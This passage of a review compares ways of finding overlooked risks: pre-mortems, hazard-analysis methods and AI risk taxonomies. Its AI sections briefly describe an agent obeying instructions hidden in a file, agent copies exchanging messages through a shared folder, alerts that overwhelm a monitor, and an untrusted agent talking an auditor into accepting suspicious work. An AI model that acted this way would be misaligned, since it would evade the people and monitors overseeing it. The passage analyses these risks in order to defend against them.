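This matters because a longer list can still miss the same categories. Suppose the museum's staff would normally list ten reasons for a failed move, but list thirteen with a pre-mortem. If the extra three are all ways for the river to flood the loading bay, the list is 30% longer but covers no new category. The staff might also become less confident in the plan without adding anything to the list. More reasons, lower confidence and new categories are separate outcomes, and only new categories directly reduce omissions.

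Even the increase in reasons depends on what researchers compare the pre-mortem with. In a 2017 experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, either with a pre-mortem or by describing the worst case. The numbers of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the two exercises. In a follow-up with 82 people and a complex, unfamiliar plan, those who did a pre-mortem gave more reasons.

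In both experiments, the two exercises also led people to spread their reasons differently across categories. A group that did both might therefore identify more categories than one that did the same exercise twice, but only if each exercise brought up categories the other missed, rather than the same ones in different proportions.

The same series of experiments also tested team performance. Fifty-two army cadets, in teams, completed six timed field exercises, half of them after a pre-mortem and half after a standard military review of their plan. After a pre-mortem, teams committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. This is better evidence of practical value than a count of reasons, but the tasks were short and the cadets could see most of what might go wrong.

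### Lower confidence

The evidence that pre-mortems reduce confidence is more consistent. Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins divided 178 university students among five conditions and asked them to assess a plan for a campus lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Collins reports that students who imagined the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

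That recovery could be a warning sign, because a team that finds and solves five problems may feel safer than it did at the start, even though it has missed a sixth.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, tested whether any exercise in imagining the future would have the same effect as a pre-mortem. They gave 53 students a plan in which a university responds to a possible security breach by making everyone change their email password within five days. Some students did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had failed completely. Others imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. The pre-mortem group lost more confidence than either of the others, and the effect was large. Keysor and colleagues conclude that a small change in procedure led to "better idea generation", but the results they report are ratings of confidence and understanding.

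Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. If a plan has a 90% chance of success and a pre-mortem lowers the team's estimate from 90% to 60%, the team's judgement has become worse. Neither experiment could detect this, because the plans were hypothetical and nobody could check whether they would have worked.

An organisation that mainly wants to reduce overconfidence may have quicker options. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

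*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports four studies with 2,345 people in total, who predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set health goals, or solved anagrams. People who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. But they also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely than the others to take action to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

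These people were working alone on their own performance, which gave them a personal reason to blame outside events. The bias could be weaker in a team assessing a shared plan, or stronger if managers fear being held responsible. It might do no harm at a hotel group that needs prompting to think about outside events such as pandemics, but an aircraft maker that blames an imagined crash on the pilots could overlook its own reliance on one sensor. A leader can ask for two lists, one of causes outside the organisation and one of mistakes its own people might make.

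### Finding risks that a real project missed

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* came closer to measuring omissions. According to Collins, the researchers recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. They trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, then gave every team the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

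The plan came from a real project that had run into serious problems nobody had foreseen. A panel of senior academics scored each team's risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. They also checked which teams had identified the unforeseen problems. The pre-mortem teams produced more risks that scored highly on both measures, and they were better at identifying those problems.

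This is the best evidence here that a pre-mortem can fill gaps in a list, because the researchers checked the lists against something outside them. But the 101 participants, in teams of four to six, formed only 17 to 25 teams, all working on the same plan. Some of the engineers may also have known the history of torpedo fuses, so the pre-mortem may have helped them remember an old disaster. That is still useful, but it would help less with a technology that has no history.

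Practitioners also speak well of the method. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 real pre-mortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. The site had reported that the pre-mortems greatly improved its teams' ability to identify risks. James Miller, a former US defence official, led a red team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and recalls that the team learned something new from every pre-mortem. Neither account shows how much the same people would have learned from an ordinary review of equal length.

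Miller and Rosenblum (2017) also explain that they held pre-mortems in government "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record" because word of the exercise could leak and weaken support for the strategy, and some participants might use it to delay or water down the plan. Those dangers are real, but a risk that nobody writes down cannot get an owner or a budget, and once the participants change jobs, the group no longer shares knowledge of it.

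### Writing alone before talking

Gallop's result doesn't show which part of the pre-mortem helped. In step 2 the team assumes failure, but in step 3 everyone writes in silence, and silent writing has advantages of its own. Keysor and colleagues cite a 1991 review in which Brian Mullen and others found, across many experiments, that people produce fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm as a group than when they work individually. One reason is that only one person can talk at a time. While the others wait, they may forget an idea or decide it's no longer worth mentioning.

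In the US Navy experiments on guessing a student's main subject, four people who listed their guesses separately and then pooled them were also more likely to include the right answer than four who worked together.

If Gallop's brainstorming teams talked from the start, silent writing alone could explain some of the pre-mortem's advantage. Researchers could separate the two effects with four sets of teams, testing pre-mortems and brainstorming each with and without silent writing.

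| | Talk from the start | Write alone first |
|---|---|---|
| "What might go wrong?" | Ordinary brainstorming | Shows the effect of writing alone |
| "It has failed. What went wrong?" | Shows the effect of assuming failure | Klein's pre-mortem |

If both of the right-hand groups did equally well, organisations could skip the imagined disaster and simply have people write first.

In a second experiment, Keysor and colleagues compared 43 students who did a pre-mortem either alone or with group discussion. They found no significant difference in confidence or in how well the students felt they understood the plan. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the researchers did not report how many ideas each group had.

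Even if people work alone first, they cannot contribute what none of them knows, such as what the storeroom assistants noticed about the coins. Who the director invites may therefore matter more than how the director runs the meeting.

### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a proposal. In 1986 the management researcher David Schweiger and colleagues compared this technique with two others in small groups of business students working on a company case. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations and examined their assumptions better than groups that looked for consensus. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily, which may help explain why organisations do not use devil's advocates more often.

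Real disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups in which someone held the minority view. The groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions. People may take an argument less seriously when they know the speaker was told to make it. This may also be one reason Israeli commanders discounted their devil's-advocate unit in 2023.

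A devil's advocate needs a claim to attack, so the technique seems best suited to misrepresented risks. Someone told to argue against the museum's flood plan would probably question whether there would be two days' warning, and might then think of the tank in the attic. They would have no obvious way to get from there to theft by staff, because the register contains no claim about it. They could attack the claim that the register is complete, but would then have to search for missing categories like everyone else.

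### Competing hypotheses and training for analysts

Intelligence agencies teach set procedures called *structured analytic techniques*, which usually include the pre-mortem and devil's advocacy. Another well-known technique is the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts write the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. They mark where each piece of evidence contradicts an explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should protect them from *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for existing beliefs.

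In 2019 Mandeep Dhami and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or not. The task had known probabilities, so the researchers could check the analysts' answers. They found mixed evidence on whether the technique reduces confirmation bias, and signs that it could make judgements less consistent and less accurate. Analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps, so the trial tested how people use it in practice rather than how well it works when followed exactly.

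The grid is a poor tool for finding omissions. If the museum's managers consider only burglary and cataloguing mistakes as explanations for the missing coins, the lack of a broken lock counts against burglary, and they conclude that the catalogue is wrong. Theft by staff would explain the evidence better, but the grid has no column for it. In Heuer's procedure, analysts first generate a full set of hypotheses, so the result depends on how well they do that step.

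Agencies can also train analysts instead of giving them a procedure. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested such training on most of the national risk analysts in one European country and found that it reduced their confirmation bias (*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*). The result is encouraging, and researchers rarely test the people who assess a country's risks. Less biased analysts may be quicker to notice evidence that a scenario is wrong. They may still not notice a missing category, since they have no belief about it to correct.

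The table compares the evidence for each technique. A blank means that the experiments described here did not test that outcome.

| Technique | More ideas or reasons | Lower confidence | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | About 30% more from assuming certainty, but no clear advantage in one of two tests against a worst-case exercise | Consistent evidence | One promising trial, with 17 to 25 teams |
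| Writing alone, then pooling | Good evidence | | Pooled lists included the right answer more often |
| Devil's advocacy | Better recommendations, though real dissent led to more ideas | | |
| Competing hypotheses | | | |
| Short training for officials | | Significant reduction in overconfidence | |

The sensible combination that takes the least effort is to invite people with different knowledge, have them write their lists alone, and pool the lists before anyone speaks. Telling participants to assume failure adds only a sentence to the instructions, so a team can include it even though the evidence for its separate effect is uncertain.

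### Pre-mortems by language models

Language models might be well suited to this task because they can produce a hundred reasons for failure in seconds and face no career risk for criticising a plan. In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) made an early comparison between students' criticisms of a plan and those from a model such as GPT-4, which they treated as a case study and a first step. Later experiments have tested related uses of models, but most measured outcomes other than the discovery of new risk categories.

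*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a pre-mortem makes models better forecasters. The researchers gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about future events and compared 37 variations of the instructions with a plain version. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The pre-mortem instruction improved the score by 0.008, which could easily be due to chance.

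The four models date from 2024, and newer ones might respond differently. The test also could not detect omissions, because the researchers had already written the questions.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) looked at whether models can predict what their own reasoning will depend on. They had models forecast the same event several times and recorded the factual questions on which the attempts disagreed, which they called *cruxes*. They also asked a model to name the cruxes in advance. A pre-mortem was one of the 11 prompts they used for questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but the main result combines all 11.

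The researchers grouped similar cruxes and counted how many groups contained both predicted and actual ones. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual".

| Forecasts | Groups with both kinds of crux | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 59 college basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 15 Metaculus questions | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The predicted and actual cruxes were therefore less alike than two random samples from the same pool would be. The model making the predictions did not have the web searches behind the Metaculus forecasts, which could explain part of the gap, but in the basketball test it had every report the forecasts drew on. Most of the models were small, so the size of the gap may differ for the strongest ones.

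If the same is true of plans, the problems a model lists in advance may differ a lot from those it would find while working through the details. A team could have the model work through the plan several times and compare the results. In the basketball test, five attempts produced 61% of the distinct cruxes that nine produced, and the total was still rising at nine. One model-run pre-mortem could therefore miss much of what the same model would find in later attempts. Further attempts would not find problems the model misses every time, just as a third team with the same checklist would not find hazards the checklist omits.

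Models can also use foresight to improve their own work. *SIMMER* (2026) tested plans that models wrote for a simulated world. Predicting the consequences of each step before taking it reduced failures in all six models. In two mid-range models, it cut immediate failures by 45% to 66%, but cut hidden failures, which show up later, by only 26%. General self-criticism reduced failures by more than 40% in the two strongest models, but it did little for the weaker ones and sometimes worsened their results.

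*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models list possible harms, think through the consequences and set themselves limits before answering a question. The test requests would breach professional ethics in medicine, finance or law, and other models rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. For one small model, Qwen-3-8B, the average rating was 3.12 with no special instructions, 2.39 with a simple instruction to be safe and 2.02 with the InvThink steps, so the steps seem to add something beyond the instruction. The result is evidence that models can apply what they know about harm before they answer, but not that they can discover new kinds, because the test requests came from known areas of harm.

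Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, did compare risk categories. They had AI agents play people affected by a companion chatbot, such as its users, designers and regulators. Each agent suggested other people who might be affected, and the agents then exchanged ideas about risks through a network. The researchers prioritised risks from agents that linked otherwise separate groups, expecting these to be less obvious.

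They then tested whether the AI-generated list helped people identify risks. Forty young chatbot users from non-Western countries formed 11 teams. Some teams started with the AI-generated list, and the others with a list from 45 AI practitioners. Every team did a Futures Wheel, an exercise in which people write an event in the middle of a page and trace its consequences outwards. Teams given the AI-generated list identified an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the others. They also named socioeconomic and environmental risks, while the teams with the practitioners' list named none of either kind.

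Eleven teams is a small sample, and some of the extra categories may have come from the list the teams had just read. Those categories would still help an organisation whose own experts had overlooked them. The result also shows how much a starting list can matter, even one that 45 practitioners compiled. But every team received a list, so the experiment cannot show whether the practitioners' list helped or hindered its readers compared with having no list.

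## Comparisons of hazard-analysis methods on the same system

In a pre-mortem, people list causes as they occur to them, so a group can skip a whole part of the system without noticing. In a hazard analysis, analysts instead draw the system and ask the same questions about every part of the drawing. Researchers have had different teams, or teams using different methods, analyse the same system to see whether their lists of hazards agree. A few have also checked the lists against incidents.

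### How three methods search

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to fix bugs. An engineer gives the agent a task, and the agent writes code and runs it on a test computer. A separate program, the monitor, reads the agent's commands and alerts the engineer if one looks dangerous. The engineer can pause the agent and must approve its changes before customers receive them.

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts write down what each component of the system is for, how and why it could fail, and what would happen if it did. They then score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. For the monitor, they would probably list "crashes overnight", which would leave the agent's commands unchecked.

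FMEA is weaker at finding hazards that arise when every component works. If the monitor correctly sends 400 alerts a day and the engineer has time to read 50, most alerts go unread although nothing has broken. FMEA also considers only one cause of an effect at a time, according to *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017).

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) looks for departures from what the designers intended. A team of five or six people applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse", "late" and "other than" to each flow in the design. In a chemical plant the flows are mostly liquids and gases in pipes, but here they are commands, files and alerts. "Late" suggests an alert that arrives after a command has finished. "Other than" might suggest a command that reaches the customers' database instead of the test copy. "Reverse"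 could lead the team to a file whose text the agent mistakes for instructions, so that the file in effect directs the agent. "Other than" covers almost any departure, but the team still has to think of the specific one.

*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts from the harm. In the first of the four stages described in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. In the third stage, they ask four questions about every control action, such as an engineer pausing an agent.

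| What if the engineer... | Possible result |
|---|---|
| does not pause the agent? | A dangerous command runs to the end |
| pauses it at a bad moment? | A half-finished change leaves a database unusable |
| pauses it too late? | The damage is already done |
| pauses it too briefly? | The agent resumes before anyone understands the problem |

Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. The engineer may wrongly believe the monitor reads every command, or a manager may be pressing to get the work finished. This stage can uncover the unread alerts that FMEA tends to miss, because the analysts examine what the engineer knows as well as whether the equipment works.

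All three methods can miss hazards that involve something left out of the system drawing. For example, five copies of the agent might run at once and all be able to write to one shared folder. If the drawing shows a single agent and no folder, it contains no component, flow or control action that would lead anyone to ask whether the copies could leave each other messages.

### How far separate analyses agree

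In a 2009 study by Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber, two hospital teams used FMEA on the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. According to a summary by Potts, Anderson and colleagues in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), the teams drew the process similarly, but only a few risks appeared on both lists, and the teams disagreed about the severity of even those.

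Potts and colleagues compared two methods at a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They held two workshops on the same day, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent six hours on a health-care version of FMEA. The other spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique, in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step went wrong.

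| | FMEA workshop | What-if workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 72 | 61 |
| Fully matched by the other list | 16 | 17 |
| Partly matched | 14 | 11 |
| Not matched | 42 | 33 |

The two groups also disagreed on the most important risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it thought needed further analysis. None of these had a full match on the other group's list, and seven had no match at all. Using capture–recapture, the researchers estimated that the service had about 190 risks, of which the two groups had together found roughly 110.

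Only one group used each method, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from the effects of the people or the extra four hours. The antibiotic study suggests the people matter a lot, because both of its teams used the same method.

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that carries out hazard analyses, reports much better agreement. When it had equivalent expert teams analyse the same industrial unit, about 80% of the findings overlapped. The consultancy has an interest in showing that its methods are reliable, but the figure is plausible because its teams were experts, whereas none of the participants in the warfarin study had used these methods before.

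Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on a system that warns a driver about an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One researcher applied STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, working from the same description, applied FMEA and found 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards corresponded to 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to cover two FMEA hazards each. Another 11 hazards appeared only on the STPA list and eight only on the FMEA list, for a total of 30 distinct hazards.

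Three of the hazards found only with STPA involved the car braking unnecessarily. Analysts look for this kind of hazard when they ask whether a command could be harmful if given. The hazards found only with FMEA included an attacker impersonating a sensor. Neither analyst found any hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this may be because the system involves little human input, although a driver could, for example, come to rely on the warnings and pay less attention to the road.

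The *STPA Primer* describes the causes found with STPA as "a superset of those identified by other techniques". That claim is hard to reconcile with the eight hazards found only with FMEA. A more skilled analyst might have found them with STPA, but if any omission can be blamed on the analyst, no comparison could count against the method. Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who had previously compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had helped to develop STPA.

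Other evidence also favours STPA. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people who used STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used FMEA, and 21% higher than those who used fault trees. They also took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA users and 28 minutes longer than the fault-tree users, which may explain some of the advantage. The NRC reports that its staff learned STPA and used it to find real flaws in control-system designs that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But any second analysis might have found some of those flaws, so a fair test would also have a fresh team repeat the traditional method.

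### Analyses checked against incidents

Two teams can agree on a system's hazards and still both miss the one that causes an accident. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests measuring recall by comparing the causes that analysts identified with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime. Researchers often compare methods with each other instead, but a few hospital studies have used incident reports.

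Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the failures that two FMEA teams had listed for vancomycin and gentamicin with three years of incident reports from the same hospital trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The last two were prescriptions that specified the wrong way of giving the drug.

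The incidents happened before the teams met, so the teams could have asked colleagues what had gone wrong or looked at the reports. This should have made the task easier than predicting incidents. Because there were so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 39% to 77%.

Using earlier incidents does avoid understating the team's recall, as later reports would by omitting any danger that the hospital prevented because the team had listed it.

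The other hospital study had a similar result. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, found that the centre's FMEA had missed 13 of 38 incidents, a recall of 66%. In both studies, analysts missed at least a third of the incidents in a routine process. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 48 of 62 studies used FMEA and only 12 used two methods.

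A clinic could make such checks part of its routine work. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, tested a reporting system linked to the clinic's existing analysis. When staff reported an incident, they saw 23 failures that the clinic had already identified. An incident that fits none of these points to an omission in that analysis while people still remember the details.

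Evidence from the chemical industry comes mostly from accidents. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, used US Chemical Safety Board investigations to show how analysts had failed to detect or appreciate hazards. Investigations of failures help explain why analyses fail, but not how often. *On the ability of process hazard analysis to identify accidents* (2003) argues that even a good-quality study can miss accident scenarios.

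### Adapting the methods to advanced AI

Mylius applied STPA to an AI company that uses an agent for research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. Other AI models and human auditors check the agent's work, and a safety team can shut it down. Mylius traced several ways these controls could fail. For example, the safety team might delay a shutdown because the company wants the research finished, or the agent might persuade an auditor that suspicious work is harmless.

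Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. Mylius compared STPA with a published sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario, but the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius recommends testing the claim by having one or two people at an AI company try STPA on a single threat model, compare the results with the risks the company has already found, and record the cost.

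Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in online services. The analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if they had done it earlier. This is encouraging, but the engineers made that judgement with hindsight, and it doesn't show how many other incidents the analysis would have missed.

The demonstration shows more about finding causes than about finding risk categories. Mylius took one of the 18 hazards in an existing threat model, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, and used STPA to help explain how it could arise. If the threat model had lacked a category, the later stages of the analysis might not have revealed it, although Mylius suggests that their results could lead a company to add new areas of risk.

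*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) addresses the search for categories more directly. It adapts *probabilistic risk assessment*, the general approach of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, in which analysts estimate how likely each path to a harm is and how severe the harm would be. In the AI version, assessors work through a taxonomy of what a system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. They then trace how each of these could lead to harm, and record their evidence and assumptions in a workbook.

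Assessors who normally consider only well-known dangers may find others this way. For the bug-fixing agent, "can run code" might lead to damage to a customer's system, and "knows about cryptography" to a weakened security product. However, the taxonomy doesn't prompt assessors to consider abilities it doesn't list. No published trial seems to show that people using the workbook find more risk categories than people given the same time without it.

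Researchers also disagree about whether to put numbers on these risks. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as factors of ten, because precise probabilities would be unrealistic for events with no history. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that quantitative modelling fails for loss of control over AI. They say that there is no established way to divide such an event into measurable steps, that there are no catastrophic cases to learn from, and that tests of how AI systems are inclined to behave are still immature.

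Broad bands are reasonable for comparing listed risks, but the total omits any path that nobody has listed. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen risks, though the bands cannot show how large it should be.

Carlucci and colleagues analysed an imaginary AI company, based on public documents, that lets an agent change its own software. They used STPA and two related methods: *systems-theoretic early concept analysis*, which looks for gaps in a written plan, and the *functional resonance analysis method*, which traces how small variations in everyday work can gradually weaken a safeguard.

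They rejected FMEA because it considers components separately, and HAZOP because it assumes that designers have clearly defined how each part should work and that nobody is trying to defeat it. These concerns are sensible, but only the FMEA analyst in the collision-avoidance study thought of the attacker, which is a reason not to drop the older methods completely.

Searching for gaps in the written plan was especially productive. In the companies' published policies and the relevant laws, Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority that could expand a model's use before an audit, but none that could restrict it. A missing role is easier to notice in a table than in a long policy because it leaves an empty row. The companies may have assigned that role without publishing it, so the finding is a reason to ask them about it but does not prove a hazard.

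Carlucci and colleagues present their study as exploratory. Because the company was imaginary, it had no incidents to compare with the hazards they found. They also expect other analysts using the same sources to draw different control structures and find different hazards.

Developers could use language models to repeat such analyses with little effort. Mylius argues that STPA is easier to delegate than open-ended discussion because its steps are small and clearly defined. However, the model could also introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool and identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors.

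Part of the paper's evidence comes from AI models that ran the tool on its own design. These runs can reveal mistakes, but they don't independently test completeness, because the models may miss the same problems each time. A stronger test would use a human team that had not seen the results, or later incidents.

### Structured questions and system boundaries

The best argument for structured methods is that they make people consider problems they would normally overlook. The missed antibiotic doses are a good example. In STPA, the first question about "the nurse gives the dose" would be what happens if the nurse does not give it, and the HAZOP guide word "no" prompts the same question. FMEA has no fixed question of this kind, so the teams had to think of it themselves. This judgement is made with hindsight, but both prompts are standard parts of their methods.

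The opposing argument is that analysts can find only hazards inside their system boundary. In the warfarin study, both groups worked from the same diagram, which covered only steps under the service's direct control. Earlier investigations and interviews had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. Both lists largely omitted those risks, yet nine of the ten participants said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

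The structure also led the FMEA group to leave out how well patients understood their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. The group discussed the subject but set it aside because it did not fit the process. Its list included failing to make sure that a patient understood a new dose, but not the wider problem.

The chemical industry has a similar gap. In *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, Tew and Bridges (2017) estimate that most analyses cover less than 10% of the hazards that arise during start-up, shutdown and maintenance of running equipment. Both work for the consultancy that reported 80% agreement between teams. The two figures are compatible because two expert teams that consider only normal operation could agree on nearly everything and both miss an explosion during start-up.

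AI analysts also have to choose system boundaries. Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs around the developer and excluded losses to society, including loss of life and loss of control over critical infrastructure. They had good reason to, because a wider system would have made the results too vague to act on. But a developer that used only this analysis could protect its own software well and still overlook ways its products harm other people.

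Boundaries do not explain all the omissions. The two antibiotic teams drew similar processes and still listed different failures, and the two warfarin groups worked from the same diagram. A second team or method is therefore likely to find many failures within the same boundary that the first missed. But if the boundary excludes a danger, a second team using the same drawing will probably miss it too.

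It would help if each team drew the system separately before anyone looked for hazards. The teams could then compare their drawings and discuss whatever appears on only one, such as the folder that the five copies of the agent share. They should also include people who deal with the system from outside, such as customers or staff at another organisation. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that fall outside the scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change. In the warfarin service, patients' understanding of their treatment would then have been recorded even though it did not fit the diagram.

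## Which risks AI taxonomies, tests and company frameworks cover

AI developers rarely have to list risks from scratch. Researchers have published dozens of taxonomies of AI risk, thousands of developers post warnings alongside their models, and the largest companies publish frontier safety frameworks. Several groups of researchers have compared these documents with each other, and one has compared them with recorded harms.

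### Published taxonomies

The largest collection of AI risk lists is *The AI Risk Repository*, a database at MIT. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched more than 17,000 records for general classifications of AI risk and asked experts for others. They excluded documents about a single industry or kind of risk. They then extracted each risk and adapted an existing taxonomy until it covered them all. The taxonomy now has seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains.

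| | 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 43 | 74 |
| Risks copied out | More than 700 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Subdomains in the average document | 34% | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Subdomains in the broadest document | 70% | 20 of 24 (83%) |

The highest coverage by any single document has risen, but the average document still omits two-thirds of the subdomains. Most of the documents come from researchers. Of the current 74, only 15 are reports, and the rest are journal articles, conference papers and preprints. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* therefore went too far in reporting the 2024 figures as showing that companies overlook nearly two-thirds of the subdomains. Some documents also have a narrow subject. A taxonomy for language models, for example, need not cover accidents with robots.

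Low coverage matters when an organisation uses one of these documents as its checklist. More than 75% of the documents discuss failures and limitations of AI systems, but only 7% cover multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact and may, for example, collude or trigger each other's failures. A developer who picked three of the documents at random would have about a one in five chance of finding multi-agent risks in at least one of them, and picking ten would raise that chance to only about half. If the chosen documents left these risks out and the developer missed them, they would be an unshared risk, since other people have already described them.

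About 62% of the risks arise after a developer releases a system and 13% before, while the rest span both periods or have no clear timing. Slattery and colleagues warn that this emphasis on risks after release could hide dangers from the development process.

The number of risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository has more than doubled since 2024, while the number of subdomains has grown by one. *Repository Update* (2025) reports that a single update added nine documents and about 200 risks. The researchers were sorting new entries into an existing scheme, and a broad heading can absorb an unusual risk without anyone noticing. The number of subdomains could therefore stay almost the same even if writers on AI risk were still describing new kinds of harm, though they may have run out. Nobody outside the team has formally tested whether other people would sort the risks in the same way.

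The 24 subdomains also come from the documents themselves, so the 33% average can show that a list is missing something, but not that the combined list is complete. The same limit applies to the overlap between two hazard-analysis teams' findings.

### Developers' warnings and recorded harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses evidence from outside the taxonomies, starting with model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. In July 2024 the site had about 461,000 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had not filled in that part of the template. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

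The researchers used GPT-4o to extract these mentions and sort them into the MIT database's seven domains. In a sample of 50, it chose the same domain as a person 84% of the time. They also had it sort 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI, and compared the mentions and cases with the 967 risks then in the MIT database.

| Kind of risk | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
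|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Most of the developers' warnings concerned bias and toxic content (44%) or failures and limitations of the model (37%). These warnings are sensible, since the same two domains account for about half of recorded incidents. The gap between warnings and incidents is widest for malicious use, with fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone making up 15% of incidents.

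One entry in the catalogue helps explain why developers miss these harms. The developer of a text-to-video model had warned that it "outputs realistic faces". The warning was accurate but did not mention criminals or victims, even though a criminal could use such a model to impersonate someone on a video call. Developers can see what a model produces by testing it, but to anticipate fraud they also have to think about who might want realistic faces and why.

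The percentages measure how often people mention a risk, so 4% is a sign of low attention, not omission. They also give a lot of weight to a few popular texts, because about 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others. This may be because developers who adapt a well-known model often keep its card. If the original developer forgot about fraud, thousands of cards could repeat the omission.

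Incident databases have a different bias, because they contain what journalists chose to report. Suppose AI causes 100 frauds and 1,000 unfair rejections of job applicants in a year, and the press reports 20 of the frauds and 10 of the rejections. Fraud would look twice as common as unfair hiring in the database, when it was a tenth as common. Rao and colleagues point out that slow, widespread harms are especially hard to trace and less likely to make the news. They therefore see researchers' attention to social and economic harm as foresight, even though such harm makes up only 4% of recorded incidents.

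This bias does not easily explain why malicious use makes up a larger share of reported incidents than of the warnings in developers' model cards. Even if journalists were three times as likely to report a malicious case as any other, malicious use would still account for about 9% of all incidents, more than twice its share of the warnings.

### Safety tests

A developer may know about a risk and still have no test for it. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, or standardised tests, and found only two that tested for behaviour nobody had foreseen. In one, researchers had language models write large numbers of test questions, some of which exposed new kinds of failure. In the other, several models interacted, which revealed problems such as herding, where models copy each other's behaviour.

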